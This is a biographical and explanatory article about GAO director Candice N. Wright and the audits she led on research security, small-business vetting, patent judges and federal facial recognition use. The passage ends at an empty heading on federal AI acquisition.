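# Candice N. Wright: career at the US Government Accountability Office and oversight of federal research and AI

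## Wright's career and her job at GAO

Candice N. Wright is a director at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), a nonpartisan agency in the legislative branch that audits federal programs and reports to Congress. She works on its Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics (STAA) team, where she oversees reviews of federally funded research, intellectual property and, increasingly, federal agencies' use of artificial intelligence (AI). GAO lists a senior official as the contact on each report, so her name appears on federal AI reports from 2025 and 2026.

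### From defense contracts to science

Wright holds a bachelor's degree in management from Bentley College and a master's in public policy from Carnegie Mellon University. Her first jobs were in the private sector, as a consultant on "human capital" (hiring and managing staff), according to her introduction at a 2022 hearing, printed in the House Judiciary Committee's *The Patent Trial and Appeal Board After 10 Years, Part II* (2022). She joined GAO in July 2004. There she worked on federal contracting, risks to the companies that supply the military, foreign military sales and homeland security, according to a speaker biography, AGA's *Candice Wright*. In 2011 she went on loan to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. She also headed GAO's office in Kabul, Afghanistan, though the biography gives no dates.

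Just before she moved to science, Wright worked on two GAO reports on foreign military sales, a program through which the US government buys weapons and services for foreign governments. One, published in August 2017, examined why the purchases run late and credited her as assistant director, the rank below the director who signed it. Her team selected seven weapon programs and reviewed 14 contracts covering 32 sales. Much of the trouble began with initial requests that did not specify the equipment, training and services the customer wanted. Some programs already used a checklist to get those details early. GAO recommended only that the Department of Defense issue guidance to spread the use of checklists, and the department agreed.

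Wright and a colleague, Leslie Ashton, then managed a review of the rough price estimates that foreign customers request before deciding whether to buy. Defense Department guidance suggests providing these estimates within 45 days. In five cases that GAO examined for its February 2019 report, they took between 45 days, for a warning system, and 320 days, for 37 communication systems. GAO said these cases did not represent the whole program. Congress had also wanted to know how the estimates compared with prices in direct commercial sales, and whether pricing discrepancies had lost American firms any business. GAO could not get the data to answer either question.

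Wright was an acting director in STAA by March 17, 2021, and a director by October 5 of that year, when she testified on foreign influence in research. She did not lead the whole STAA team then or later, although Nextgov's *GAO* (2021), which covered her March testimony, may suggest otherwise by calling her acting director of the STAA "office".

### STAA and her place in it

GAO began assessing new technologies in 2002. The Office of Technology Assessment, a separate congressional agency, had pioneered this kind of study before Congress defunded the agency in fiscal year 1996. In January 2019 GAO gathered its work in this area into STAA. GAO's web page *Technology & Science* (2020) lists the team's four tasks as assessing technologies, auditing federal science programs, compiling good practice in engineering and cost estimation, and running a lab that tries out new methods of data analysis.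 The team had 49 staff in 2019 and expected 175 in 2025, according to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025).

The first two tasks lead to different products. A technology assessment explains how a technology such as fusion energy or generative AI works and offers policymakers options. An audit examines whether an agency is running a program properly and recommends fixes. Wright's stated portfolio is mostly audit work on federally funded research, the protection and management of intellectual property, and federal efforts to bring new technologies to market and make the US economy more competitive. GAO's *Intellectual Property*, which names her as contact, is typical of this work. It makes eight recommendations to the US Patent and Trademark Office, including setting an overall goal for patent quality and finding better measures of what a patent is worth.

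Wright's biographies don't list AI in that portfolio. Their list has been too narrow since at least July 2022, when the chair of that month's hearing read out the same subjects three weeks after Wright had testified to another committee about facial recognition. Wright shares GAO's AI work with others at the agency. Since 2018, STAA, the Information Technology and Cybersecurity team and others have together issued more than 60 audit reports on AI in government and its wider effects.

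The organization chart that GAO (2026) published in July lists John Neumann as managing director of STAA and Sterling Thomas as GAO's chief scientist. The chart goes no lower than the heads of teams, so it would not show a director such as Wright. Her name on GAO's AI reports of 2026 is better evidence that she has stayed in the post. She is one of several officials who lead reviews in the team's field, and their subjects overlap. For example, GAO's *Small Business Research Programs* (2025), on two programs that fund research by small firms, is close to her commercialization work but names Hilary M. Benedict as contact.

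### How a review works

GAO does most of its audits because a congressional committee asks for them or because a law or committee report requires them. It can also start work on its own initiative, but requests and mandates take priority. The 2017 arms sales review came from a provision in a House committee report, and the 2019 review came from the defense authorization law for fiscal year 2018.

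A review that Wright led on the patent system shows the rest of the process. Panels of three judges at the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, part of the patent office, decide disputes over whether patents are valid. Some people who had appeared before the board suspected that managers were pressuring the judges. Leaders of a House Judiciary subcommittee commissioned the review in June 2021 (IPWatchdog, 2022). One of them, Darrell Issa, later said they had "allegations, but not substantiation".

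GAO's job at that point was to find out what it could establish. Government auditing standards require it to gather enough suitable evidence to give its findings a reasonable basis. Wright (2022), in *Patent Trial and Appeal Board*, described how the team went about it:

- It sent a survey to all 234 judges below the board's executive management, after trying out the questions on six judges and having two subject experts and a GAO survey specialist check them. Of the 234, 204 replied (87 percent).
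- It compared those who replied with those who did not, by length of service, location and specialty, and found no discernible gap.
- Two people independently sorted the judges' written comments into themes and then settled their differences.
- It interviewed 12 judges and 23 outside individuals or groups, including patent owners, their opponents and former judges.

In the write-up of the survey, "most" judges means more than 60 percent of those who answered a question, and "some" means fewer than 40 percent. The main result was that 75 percent said oversight by the office's directors and the board's managers had affected their independence, and nearly a quarter called the effect large. These answers describe the judges' experiences and don't show how many rulings came out differently. Some judges said that management rarely influenced the merits of a case.

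Before publishing a report, GAO sends a draft to the agency it reviewed, which can correct errors and say whether it agrees. In the patent case, the Commerce Department, which includes the patent office, replied in a letter to Wright, cited in Mondaq's *GAO Provides Recommendations Into Oversight of USPTO Judicial Decision Making*. GAO published the final report, *Patent Trial and Appeal Board* (2022), that December and called for more transparency in how the office oversees its judges. In May 2022, before GAO had recommended anything, the office had made management's review of draft decisions voluntary for the judges.

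GAO addresses each recommendation to a named agency or official and asks for a specific action. It lists the recommendation publicly as open until it confirms what the agency has done, but it cannot force anyone to act. In 2017, GAO recommended that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set goals for the size and skills of its workforce beyond the two-year budget cycle. The commission began forecasting its workload five years out, but its officials said they did not plan to set the goals, because they doubted they could do so accurately enough.

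By its own count, STAA made 210 recommendations in its audits from 2019 to early 2025. Agencies agreed with 194 of them but had carried out only 94. However, about a third of the audit reports dated from fiscal year 2024 alone, and agencies had had little time to respond to those.

### Testimony to Congress

Wright has testified at least four times, always to a House committee or subcommittee.

| Date | House panel | Subject | Her title |
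|---|---|---|---|
| March 17, 2021 | Science Committee, Subcommittee on Investigations and Oversight | The federal science and technology workforce | Acting director |
| October 5, 2021 | Science Committee | Foreign influence on federally funded research | Director |
| June 29, 2022 | Science Committee, Subcommittee on Investigations and Oversight | Facial recognition in federal agencies | Director |
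| July 21, 2022 | Judiciary Committee, Subcommittee on Courts, Intellectual Property, and the Internet | Management pressure on patent judges | Director |

GAO testimony usually presents work the agency has already published. Wright's testimony for the first of these hearings, *Science and Technology* (2021), drew on reports issued mainly between March 2015 and February 2021. She grouped their findings under workforce planning, pay and hiring, and the working environment, and updated the status of earlier recommendations. In October 2019, for example, GAO had recommended that 18 agencies finish planning for their information technology staff. Thirteen had agreed, but none had fully done so by March 2021.

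The patent testimony was an exception because the review was unfinished and its findings were preliminary. One member, Thomas Massie, complained about this at the hearing. He asked whether the team had talked to inventors who had lost a patent at the board and then could not get a court to review the case. Wright said she knew of none, and that the outside group was small, with only a handful of patent owners.

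### Whose findings they are

A GAO report with Wright's name on it presents the agency's findings, not her personal opinions. Committees or laws usually set the question, a team collects the evidence under published standards, and the agency under review can object. Wright is named as the person for readers to contact and the official who will answer to Congress for the work. She has real influence over how a team carries out a review, but the finished text doesn't distinguish her judgment from anyone else's.

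At the patent hearing, Wright spoke for GAO, while two of the other witnesses, both former patent judges, told the subcommittee that they spoke only for themselves. When a member asked what Congress should do, she answered "from GAO's perspective" and spoke only about the need for transparency. Issa pressed her on whether a director of the patent office had secretly reversed a decision. Her written statement reported that some judges said a director or manager had directly influenced the outcome of one of their cases without telling the parties. Wright replied that the judges had felt pressure, but that GAO could not confirm which changes they had adopted or whether any of them amounted to a reversal.

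Journalists sometimes attribute GAO's words to Wright. Nextgov's story on the March 2021 hearing quoted her as having written that GAO had "long-standing concerns" about how agencies manage their staff. The sentence comes from GAO's one-page summary of the testimony, and the concerns go back to 2001, three years before GAO hired her.

The closest thing to a personal statement from Wright is *Hiring for the Future of the Science and Technology Enterprise*, an essay she signed in Issues in Science and Technology in the fall of 2021. Most of it restates the March testimony, including the same three areas for improvement, and she writes "we" for GAO nearly throughout. But the essay is looser and more urgent than an audit report. She calls the federal hiring process so cumbersome that managers often bypass it and use contractors, and she warns that failing to give workers what they need puts American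 research and the country's standing at risk. An audit would have to support such a warning with evidence about a particular agency. The essay can fairly count as her own view, though she was writing as a GAO official and nearly every fact in it comes from GAO's reports.

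## Foreign influence on federally funded research

On October 5, 2021, Wright testified to two subcommittees of the House Science Committee about scientists who take federal money while hiding ties to a foreign government. Her statement, *Federal Research* (Wright, 2021), put federal spending on university science and engineering research at about $44.5 billion in fiscal year 2019. It summarized a December 2020 GAO report, also titled *Federal Research* (2020), which covered the five agencies that provide almost 90 percent of that kind of spending: the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy, NASA, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation (NSF).

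NIH had warned universities in August 2018 about foreign talent recruitment programs, which offer researchers salaries, funding or lab space in return for their expertise. Some of these programs are legitimate, but others push participants toward unethical or criminal conduct. Wright gave the example of a former Emory University researcher who did federally funded biomedical work there while doing similar research at two Chinese universities. The agency funding him began to suspect the overlap when it reviewed his grant proposals, and the university and then federal investigators looked into it. In May 2020 he pleaded guilty to leaving hundreds of thousands of dollars in foreign income off his tax returns. The conviction did not address his overlapping jobs, which were a matter for grant rules, and GAO found gaps in those rules.

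### What the agencies asked researchers to disclose

A financial conflict of interest arises when a researcher, or the researcher's spouse or dependent child, has a financial interest that could significantly affect the research. For example, a scientist would have one if they tested a drug while holding shares in the foreign company that makes it. A non-financial conflict, also called a conflict of commitment, arises when someone's obligations to different employers or institutions clash. The Emory researcher's posts in China would have raised this problem even if unpaid. Free laboratory space from a foreign university can also raise it.

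In 2020, NSF, NIH and NASA had agency-wide conflict-of-interest policies, while the Defense and Energy departments had none. The NSF and NIH policies dated from the mid-1990s and specified which financial interests researchers had to report to their universities. NASA's simply required researchers to disclose all conflicts. None of the three specifically mentioned foreign interests. NSF and NIH officials replied that a duty to disclose all financial interests obviously included foreign ones, which seems fair. Their answer was weaker on non-financial conflicts, which none of the policies defined.

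All five agencies collected some of the information needed to detect foreign influence by requiring grant applicants to list their professional appointments, other support and outside collaborations. But the agencies mainly used the answers to check whether a researcher could do the work and whether someone else was already paying for it. NIH and Energy officials said they also looked for foreign influence, while NSF and Defense officials said they did not. NASA used the answers to enforce a law that bars it from working bilaterally with China.

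Agencies left universities to monitor financial conflicts, reasoning that grants go to universities, not individuals. Typically, a researcher reports an interest, and the university decides whether it is a conflict and draws up a plan to remove or reduce it. If the university can't do so but lets the research go ahead, it tells the agency. All 11 universities in GAO's sample had public policies on both kinds of conflict, so their written policies were more complete than the agencies'. However, each had received more than $500 million in research grants over two years, and smaller institutions may have been less prepared.

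GAO interviewed lead researchers at eight universities, and those at six did not know what a talent recruitment program was or how to spot one. All five agencies had already handled cases involving foreign influence, but only NSF and NIH had written procedures for dealing with people who failed to disclose information.

### The nine recommendations since 2020

GAO made nine recommendations to six agencies. It asked the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to issue guidance that was still under review, and it asked all five funding agencies to define and address non-financial conflicts of interest. It also asked NASA and the Defense and Energy departments to write down how they would enforce disclosure. NSF neither agreed nor disagreed, and the others agreed. No agency had finished implementing its recommendations when Wright testified. GAO, which lists Wright as the contact,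 now counts seven of the nine as implemented.

| Agency | What GAO asked for | Status as of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House science office | Guidance on foreign threats to research | Done, January 2022 |
| NSF | Definition of non-financial conflicts | Done, January 2024 |
| NASA | Definition; enforcement procedures | Both done, October 2024 |
| NIH | Definition of non-financial conflicts | Done, April 2026 |
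| Energy | Agency-wide policy; enforcement procedures | Both done, July 2026 |
| Defense | Agency-wide policy; enforcement procedures | Both in draft, expected by January 31, 2027 |

The agencies told GAO in 2020 that they were waiting for the White House. That explains the first year or so of delay, and perhaps the delay until November 2023, when an interagency council published common disclosure forms. It is a poor explanation for the delay at the Defense Department, which agreed with both recommendations and will have taken six years to carry them out even if it meets its current target.

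Some fixes are also narrower than a policy rewrite. NSF and NIH satisfied GAO by adopting the common forms, which contain the missing definition. NIH has not yet added the change to its main grants policy document, but applicants must already comply with the forms.

Universities had also asked for timely warnings about specific threats. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), sent to the White House science office in June, said that agencies still had trouble sharing information on research security risks within the government.

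### Security checks on small firms

Federal research money also goes to small companies, which may have no compliance office to catch a conflict. Congress created the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) program in 1982. Agencies that spend at least $100 million a year on outside research must set aside 3.2 percent of that money for the program, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026). The Small Business Technology Transfer (STTR) program, created in 1992, supports joint projects between small firms and research institutions. Eleven agencies run SBIR programs, and six of those also run STTR programs. In fiscal year 2023, the two programs made more than 6,300 awards worth about $4.5 billion. Phase I awards pay firms to test whether an idea is feasible, and Phase II awards pay for further development.

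The SBIR and STTR Extension Act of 2022 told each agency to start vetting applicants for security risks by June 27, 2023. It set out four things to check:

- **Cybersecurity:** whether the firm protects its systems well enough to keep others from stealing the research.
- **Patents:** whether the firm's filings reveal relationships with foreign organizations.
- **Employees:** whether staff have affiliations with, or financial obligations to, foreign countries.
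- **Ownership:** whether foreign investors or lenders have a hold over the firm.

The act names China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as countries of concern and lets the secretary of state add others. It also requires GAO to report on the vetting. Wright is the contact on all three reports so far, the first of which came out in November 2023.

By August 2024, every agency except the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had found some risk. Cases GAO described that November show how much the funding decisions depended on judgment. The Air Force turned down a firm that had filed patents with a university linked to the Chinese government and had not disclosed significant Chinese venture capital. NASA funded a firm that had disclosed a small investment from a company partly owned by a Chinese state aerospace corporation, but monitored it more closely. The Department of Education identified a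 risk in one application because someone on it had studied in a country of concern, but made the award because that person had had no ties there in the past ten years.

In that report, GAO recommended only that EPA, NASA and the Department of Homeland Security write down how their program offices should get help from counterintelligence staff. EPA and NASA have done so. GAO reported that its recommendation to Homeland Security was still open in early 2026.

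### The 12 best practices

The Small Business Administration, which oversees both programs, issued 12 best practices for the vetting in March 2023. The 2022 act requires agencies to follow the applicable ones "to the extent practicable". For its January 2026 report, GAO compared the best practices with what the 11 agencies were doing as of August 2025. In the larger departments it looked only at the part that made the most awards, so within the Defense Department it reviewed only the Air Force.

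| Best practice | Agencies following it fully, of 11 |
|---|---|
| Use the standard form for disclosing foreign ties | 11 |
| Check several sources of information | 11 |
| Concentrate on proposals that have passed a merit review | 11 |
| Track the cost, time and results of vetting | 10 |
| Vet every new award | 10 |
| Encourage security training | 10 |
| Match cybersecurity checks to federal standards | 9 |
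| Document a risk-based process | 8 |
| Tell applicants that disclosure does not mean denial | 7 |
| Say which individuals must disclose | 6 |
| Limit the burden of updating disclosures | 3 |
| Refer risks to enforcement authorities | 3 (the other eight had nothing they thought serious enough to refer) |

The most common gap, a small one found at eight agencies, was the lack of a written instruction telling award recipients to report significant changes within 30 days. Homeland Security and NASA officials said they had overlooked this. NIH was the only agency with no gaps.

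NSF had the most. It did not routinely assess applicants' cybersecurity because its officials thought such small, new companies had little to protect, even though the program is meant to fund valuable new technology. NSF also had no consistent way to confirm that staff had vetted every award. The Department of Agriculture did not assess cybersecurity either, because it assumed that training applicants would be enough.

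These ratings measure whether agencies have procedures, which is easier to establish than whether the procedures catch anyone. The closest figure to a result is the 321 proposals that the Air Force referred to its investigators for counterintelligence reasons between March 2023 and June 2025. GAO did not report how many of those suspicions proved correct.

GAO made 26 recommendations, seven of them to NSF. Twenty-five were for ten agencies to close particular gaps, and one was for the Small Business Administration to use its regular meetings with the agencies to explain what the practices mean. The agencies agreed with all 26. GAO listed them all as open in February 2026, only weeks after publication.

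Homeland Security had declined to tell applicants that disclosure does not mean denial, because some disclosures could disqualify them. That disagreement became more important in April 2026, when a new law renewed the programs through September 2031 after a six-month lapse and widened the grounds on which agencies must reject a firm. The text in the Congressional Record (2026) covers security risks that connect a firm to anyone on eight government lists, including lists of Chinese military companies, and risks whose main source is classified. Foreign involvement still does not disqualify a firm by itself, so the reassurance remains accurate if agencies word it carefully, but applicants now have more reason to doubt it.

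The law also directs agencies to set up a process for telling rejected firms why they were turned down, where security allows, and to make clear that they can apply again. It extends the period for GAO's study of the vetting from three years to eight, so the series Wright has led should continue.

### The dispute over discrimination

Wright's 2021 testimony acknowledged the need to keep research open to collaboration but did not discuss whether security checks might discriminate against scientists by race or origin. That risk comes partly from what the checks examine. Since 1985, US policy has generally been to leave basic research open and to classify results when secrecy is necessary. The newer security rules focus instead on researchers' relationships and behavior, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025) explains. Officials therefore examine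 people's jobs, funders and foreign contacts, and scientists with family or professional roots in China are likely to have more for them to examine.

Universities and civil society groups say such checks may unfairly target scientists of Chinese or Asian descent. Another objection is that restrictions may deter foreign-born scientists and slow research, which could weaken national security. More than 20 percent of the US science and engineering workforce is foreign-born, according to an Institute for Defense Analyses estimate cited by the Congressional Research Service.

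Five House members asked GAO to examine the discrimination question. Hilary Benedict, not Wright, is the contact on the result, GAO's *Research Security* (2026), published in January. It covers the same five funding agencies as Wright's testimony. Under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, their security work must not "target, stigmatize, or discriminate" by race, ethnicity or national origin. GAO identified five safeguards and found uneven use of them:

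- **Written procedures:** only NIH had fully documented how it identifies improper influence, deals with violations and reduces risks from ties that researchers have properly disclosed.
- **Demographic data:** only NIH had data it could use to compare how its reviews treated different groups.
- **Several levels of review:** all five agencies had these.
- **Staff training on discrimination:** NSF required it, the Defense and Energy departments were developing it, and NASA and NIH had none.
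- **Public commitments from leaders:** Energy, NIH and NSF had made them.

GAO used NIH data to test the objection at that agency. The data covered 657 allegations from 2017 to 2024, of which 570 involved China. Most of the cases concerned researchers who identified as Asian, and differences in investigations by race remained statistically significant after GAO adjusted for citizenship and year. Chinese recruitment programs may target ethnically Chinese researchers, which could explain some or all of this pattern. GAO found no significant difference by race in the share of cases that ended in a serious violation.

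GAO concluded that the data did not indicate discrimination in the outcomes of NIH's reviews. This is real evidence against the charge, because if NIH had been opening cases against Asian scientists on weaker grounds, fewer of those cases would probably have ended in serious violations. It is not conclusive, since NIH itself decided which violations were serious, and a comparison of 657 cases could miss a modest difference. Similar outcomes also do not account for the strain on scientists who came under suspicion and had done nothing wrong.

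Those scientists may also struggle to defend themselves. The university usually answers an allegation because it holds the grant. People GAO interviewed said that universities may put their relationship with the funding agency first. NIH officials said that individuals could appeal without their university, but that nobody had.

GAO made seven recommendations. It asked NASA and NSF to document how they reduce risks from disclosed foreign ties, and it asked all five agencies to assess whether their safeguards give reasonable assurance against discrimination, which none had done. NASA and NIH agreed, NSF said it would consider the idea, and the Defense Department did not comment.

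The Energy Department disagreed, saying that it had designed its process to prevent discrimination and that its civil rights staff had reviewed it. GAO replied that the department still had not analyzed whether the safeguards worked. GAO's argument is stronger, since a sound design doesn't guarantee fair decisions. But GAO's remedy will be hard to carry out well, because the four agencies other than NIH do not plan to collect demographic data for these reviews, citing costs, legal limits and researchers' fears about how officials would use the information. GAO's web page *Equal Opportunity*, with updates as late as August 2026, still listed all seven recommendations as open.

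## Facial recognition in federal agencies

Facial recognition software compares the face in one photo with the faces in others. On June 29, 2022, Wright testified about federal agencies' use of it at an online hearing of a House Science subcommittee. The other witnesses were Charles Romine of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests such software, and Arun Ross, a computer scientist at Michigan State University. Romine and Ross spoke mainly about ways to protect privacy.

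Facial recognition software first turns a photo or video still into a template, a mathematical representation of the face. Wright (2022) explained in *Facial Recognition Technology* that an algorithm then compares that template with others and calculates how similar they are. Verification, or one-to-one matching, compares a new photo with a stored photo of the person someone claims to be, as when a phone's owner unlocks it. Identification, or one-to-many matching, compares a photo with a whole gallery, as when an investigator searches mugshots for an unknown suspect. A false match may unlock a phone for the wrong person, and in a criminal investigation it can lead officers to pursue an innocent person.

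### The reports behind the testimony

Like most GAO testimony, Wright's statement summarized published work. She was a contact on only one of the three reports behind it, GAO's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2021), an August survey for which she shared the role with Gretta Goodwin, another GAO official. Goodwin also spoke for a narrower June report on law enforcement with the same main title, GAO's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2021), and was the contact for GAO's July 2021 testimony on its findings. In Defense One's *20 Federal Agencies Used Face-Recognition Tech in 2019-20* (2021), Goodwin said the June report aimed to give the "lay of the land". GAO's *Facial Recognition* (2020), on airports and borders, lists Rebecca Gambler as its contact.

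The June and August reports are based on separate surveys, which are easy to confuse because some agencies in one survey belong to departments in the other.

| | August 2021 report | June 2021 report |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies surveyed | The 24 largest | 42 that employ law enforcement officers |
| Period | Fiscal year 2020 | April 2018 to March 2020 |
| Agencies using the technology | 18, for any purpose | 14, in criminal investigations |

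### What the largest agencies did with it

The most common use in the August survey was unlocking work phones, which 14 of the 18 agencies let staff do with their faces. Two, the General Services Administration and the Social Security Administration, were testing the technology to verify people who log in to government websites. Eight of the 18 reported no use beyond this kind of digital access, so the total is a poor measure of surveillance.

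Six agencies used facial recognition to generate leads in criminal investigations, and five used it to guard buildings or other sites. One of the five scanned live video for people on watchlists, so guards didn't need to memorize faces.

Agencies often relied on photo collections held by other organizations. Three had access to systems in 29 states and seven localities, and six used commercial systems, mostly for law enforcement. Four of those six used Clearview AI, a company that searches publicly available images. Wright told the subcommittee that the Department of Homeland Security used Clearview AI to identify victims and perpetrators in child exploitation cases. Ten agencies planned to expand their use of facial recognition by fiscal year 2023.

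### Systems that agencies did not track

The June survey found a more serious problem at the 14 agencies that used facial recognition in criminal investigations. All of them had used non-federal systems, which are owned by a state, a locality or a company, and 13 had no way to track which of these systems their staff used. The exception, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), was still setting up its tracking process and drawing up a list of approved technologies.

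One agency first told GAO that its employees did not use non-federal systems, then polled them and learned that they had run more than 1,000 searches on one such system. Another agency had to ask its field staff, who answered from memory, and its officials could not promise that the answers were complete.

GAO asked only whether agencies knew which systems their staff used, not whether they logged every search. An agency that does not know this cannot check whether a system is accurate or whether its use complies with privacy law. The system's owner might also reveal a suspect's photo during an investigation. A data breach could do lasting harm because people cannot change their faces as they would a stolen password.

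GAO asked each of the 13 agencies to start tracking non-federal systems and then assess the risks of using them. By April 2022, only the Secret Service, the Fish and Wildlife Service and the Food and Drug Administration had begun tracking, and none of the three had assessed the risks.

Airlines helped Customs and Border Protection (CBP) photograph travelers leaving the country, and CBP restricted how they could keep or use the photos. By May 2020, however, CBP had audited only one of its more than 20 airline partners. A 2019 breach in a CBP pilot program had already exposed about 184,000 traveler images, and at least 19 ended up on the dark web, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026). CBP's privacy notices were also sometimes missing or out of date, and they gave travelers little information on how to opt out.

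### Wright's exchanges with members

Jay Obernolte, the subcommittee's senior Republican, mixed up the two surveys. He said the finding about 13 of 14 agencies had alarmed him until he concluded that most of the cases involved people unlocking their own phones. Wright agreed that future surveys should separate such uses, but she corrected his reading. She said the problem was "the use of non-federal systems to conduct facial image searches", according to the transcript, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Privacy in the Age of Biometrics* (2023). She added that headquarters might not know what regional and local offices were doing.

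He then asked whether purchasing records could fill the gap. Wright replied that agencies sometimes bought access and sometimes used a system during a trial period. Those records could easily omit the trials.

Stephanie Bice, a Republican from Oklahoma, asked whether any federal law required agencies to track this information. Wright did not say yes or no, but described two laws:

- **The Privacy Act of 1974** limits how agencies collect, use and disclose personal information, which includes photos. An agency that sets up a system of records must publish a notice explaining what it holds, about whom, and how people can correct it.
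- **The E-Government Act of 2002** requires agencies, where applicable, to carry out privacy impact assessments. These analyze how a federal system collects, stores, shares and manages personal information, and agencies must publish them if practicable.

Officials at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had also told GAO that privacy requirements generally apply to systems that contractors run on the government's behalf. As Wright described them, these requirements do not include keeping a list of the outside systems that agency staff use. But she pointed out that an agency that does not know about a system has probably not assessed its privacy risks.

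Bice asked whether Congress should require periodic assessments. Wright answered that the E-Government Act already called for assessments and that agencies' practice varied, and she suggested that GAO could examine it. She did not say whether existing law required agencies to repeat the assessments at intervals.

She was more direct about the harm of not tracking the use of outside systems. Poor images or unreliable data could produce false matches, leading investigators to pursue a useless lead or miss a good one. People may never have agreed to have their photos taken or used this way. Outside systems could also add to the government's long-standing cybersecurity problems.

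Wright came closest to policy advice when Ed Perlmutter, a Democrat from Colorado, asked what Congress could do to protect privacy. She suggested starting with federal agencies and holding them accountable for what data they collect, why they collect it, and how they store, share and destroy it. Congress could then consider which uses to permit or restrict. She said that "this is all about tradeoffs" and did not name any use that Congress should ban.

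Wright ended her opening statement by saying that facial recognition "is not going away" and that demand for it would probably grow, so agencies would have to balance its benefits against data security and privacy.

Obernolte worried more about losing the technology's benefits. He warned against "an overly heavy-handed approach" and gave two examples of uses that could be lost: Ukraine's use of Clearview AI to identify dead combatants, and software that helps police find victims of sex trafficking. He said that as a California legislator he had seen misguided bills that could have effectively banned the technology. This is a good argument against broad bans, but not against GAO's recommendations, which let agencies keep using facial recognition as long as they know which systems they use and what the risks are. Obernolte himself welcomed the scrutiny of federal agencies, and later in the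 hearing he said that "government has a coercive power that other entities don't".

### Later reviews

Wright had told Obernolte that GAO was already studying how law enforcement agencies acquire commercial systems. That work appears to have become GAO's *Facial Recognition Services* (2023), which examined seven agencies in DHS and the Department of Justice. All seven initially used such services without requiring staff to be trained in facial recognition. The six with usable data ran about 60,000 searches in total before requiring any training. At the FBI, only 10 of the 196 people who had used one service had completed the training.

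Wright was the contact for GAO's *Biometric Identification Technologies* (2024), which examined how facial recognition, fingerprinting and similar tools affect disadvantaged communities. The technologies had become more accurate in laboratory tests, but researchers had tested them far less in real-world use. The press had reported at least six false arrests since 2019 that followed inaccurate matches, all of African Americans.

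GAO found little data on the wider effects, so it interviewed 44 stakeholders, including advocacy groups, vendors and government users. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which GAO consulted, stressed in its *GAO Reports More Negatives Than Positives to Police Use of Facial Recognition* (2024) that the reported harms of police use outnumbered the benefits. That balance partly reflects whom GAO chose to interview, and it doesn't measure how often the harms or benefits occur.

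The 2024 report went further on policy than Wright had at the hearing. Its five options for policymakers included comprehensive privacy laws or guidance, and regulation proportionate to risk. GAO presented these as considerations, not recommendations, and they don't show that Wright's own view had changed.

### Where the recommendations stand

Agencies have now acted on most of what GAO recommended in its 2020, June 2021 and 2023 reports.

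| Report | Made | Implemented | Closed for other reasons | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airports and borders, 2020 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Law enforcement, June 2021 | 26 | 17 | 4 | 5 |
| Commercial services, 2023 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 3 |

Eleven of the 13 agencies in the June 2021 report now have a way to track non-federal facial recognition systems. As of March 2026, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives and the Drug Enforcement Administration still did not. An interim Justice Department policy from December 2023 requires both to have one, but they told GAO that the final policy was on hold and that they were waiting for direction. Neither had assessed the risks. The State Department's Bureau of Diplomatic Security had issued a tracking policy but had not shown GAO a risk assessment. In three recommendations from 2023 that remain open, GAO asked the Justice Department and the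 Department of Homeland Security to settle outstanding privacy requirements, and asked the Justice Department to check whether its agencies follow the department's privacy process.

Some of the closed recommendations are less reassuring than their status suggests. GAO closed the recommendation on auditing airlines after CBP produced an audit plan and carried out ten assessments over three fiscal years, which falls well short of showing that CBP had checked every partner. GAO closed another as not implemented because CBP had dropped its target of photographing 97 percent of departing travelers.

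GAO also closed four risk assessment recommendations as no longer valid because the agencies said they had stopped using non-federal systems and had no plans to resume. Two of these agencies, the Park Police and the Fish and Wildlife Service, belong to the Department of the Interior. In 2024, officials told GAO that Interior had recommended a moratorium and had received assurances that none of its law enforcement offices was using the technology. But Kimery (2026), in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*, reported that the Bureau of Indian Affairs, an Interior bureau not covered by GAO's 2021 recommendations, had Clearview AI running months before it sought six accounts for missing-person cases. The assurances may have been true in 2024, but this shows how quickly they can go out of date.

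A later audit has also cast doubt on one of the more favorable findings in Wright's testimony, that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had built privacy protections into its airport pilot. GAO had cautioned that it was too early for a full assessment. In September 2026, Kimery reported in *DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access* that the DHS inspector general had found that a TSA vendor could extract images of travelers' passports and driver's licenses without the agency's knowledge.

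### Federal rules in 2026

Congress has not passed a comprehensive law on federal use of facial recognition, as Legis1 noted in an article on the Congressional Research Service's May 2026 report. The privacy laws that Wright described to Bice still apply. Some states have gone further. Colorado and Washington, for example, require a warrant or court order for certain uses, such as continuous surveillance.

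A DHS rule that took effect in December 2025 expanded CBP's use of facial recognition to all noncitizens entering or leaving the country. US citizens can opt out.

ICE officers in the field use an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people from a smartphone photo. It draws on government databases with more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). A DHS document quoted in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* allows officers to use it on anyone, regardless of citizenship. ICE does not have to let people opt out, and it keeps each photo for 15 years. Ban the Cams, a campaign against such surveillance, reports in *ICE and CBP's Face-Recognition App Can't Actually Verify Who People Are* (2026) that DHS weakened its privacy reviews and removed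 department-wide limits on facial recognition before approving the app.

ICE was the only agency in GAO's 2021 survey with a process for tracking the use of outside facial recognition systems. Mobile Fortify searches the government's own databases, so GAO's 2021 recommendations probably would not cover it.

Members of Congress have proposed different responses. The ICE Out of Our Faces Act, introduced in February 2026, would bar ICE and CBP from using facial recognition to monitor people. The Facial Recognition Act of 2025 would let law enforcement agencies keep using the technology but require NIST to test their systems every year for accuracy and bias. These annual tests are closer to the periodic checks Bice asked about, although she asked about privacy.

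## How federal agencies use and buy AI

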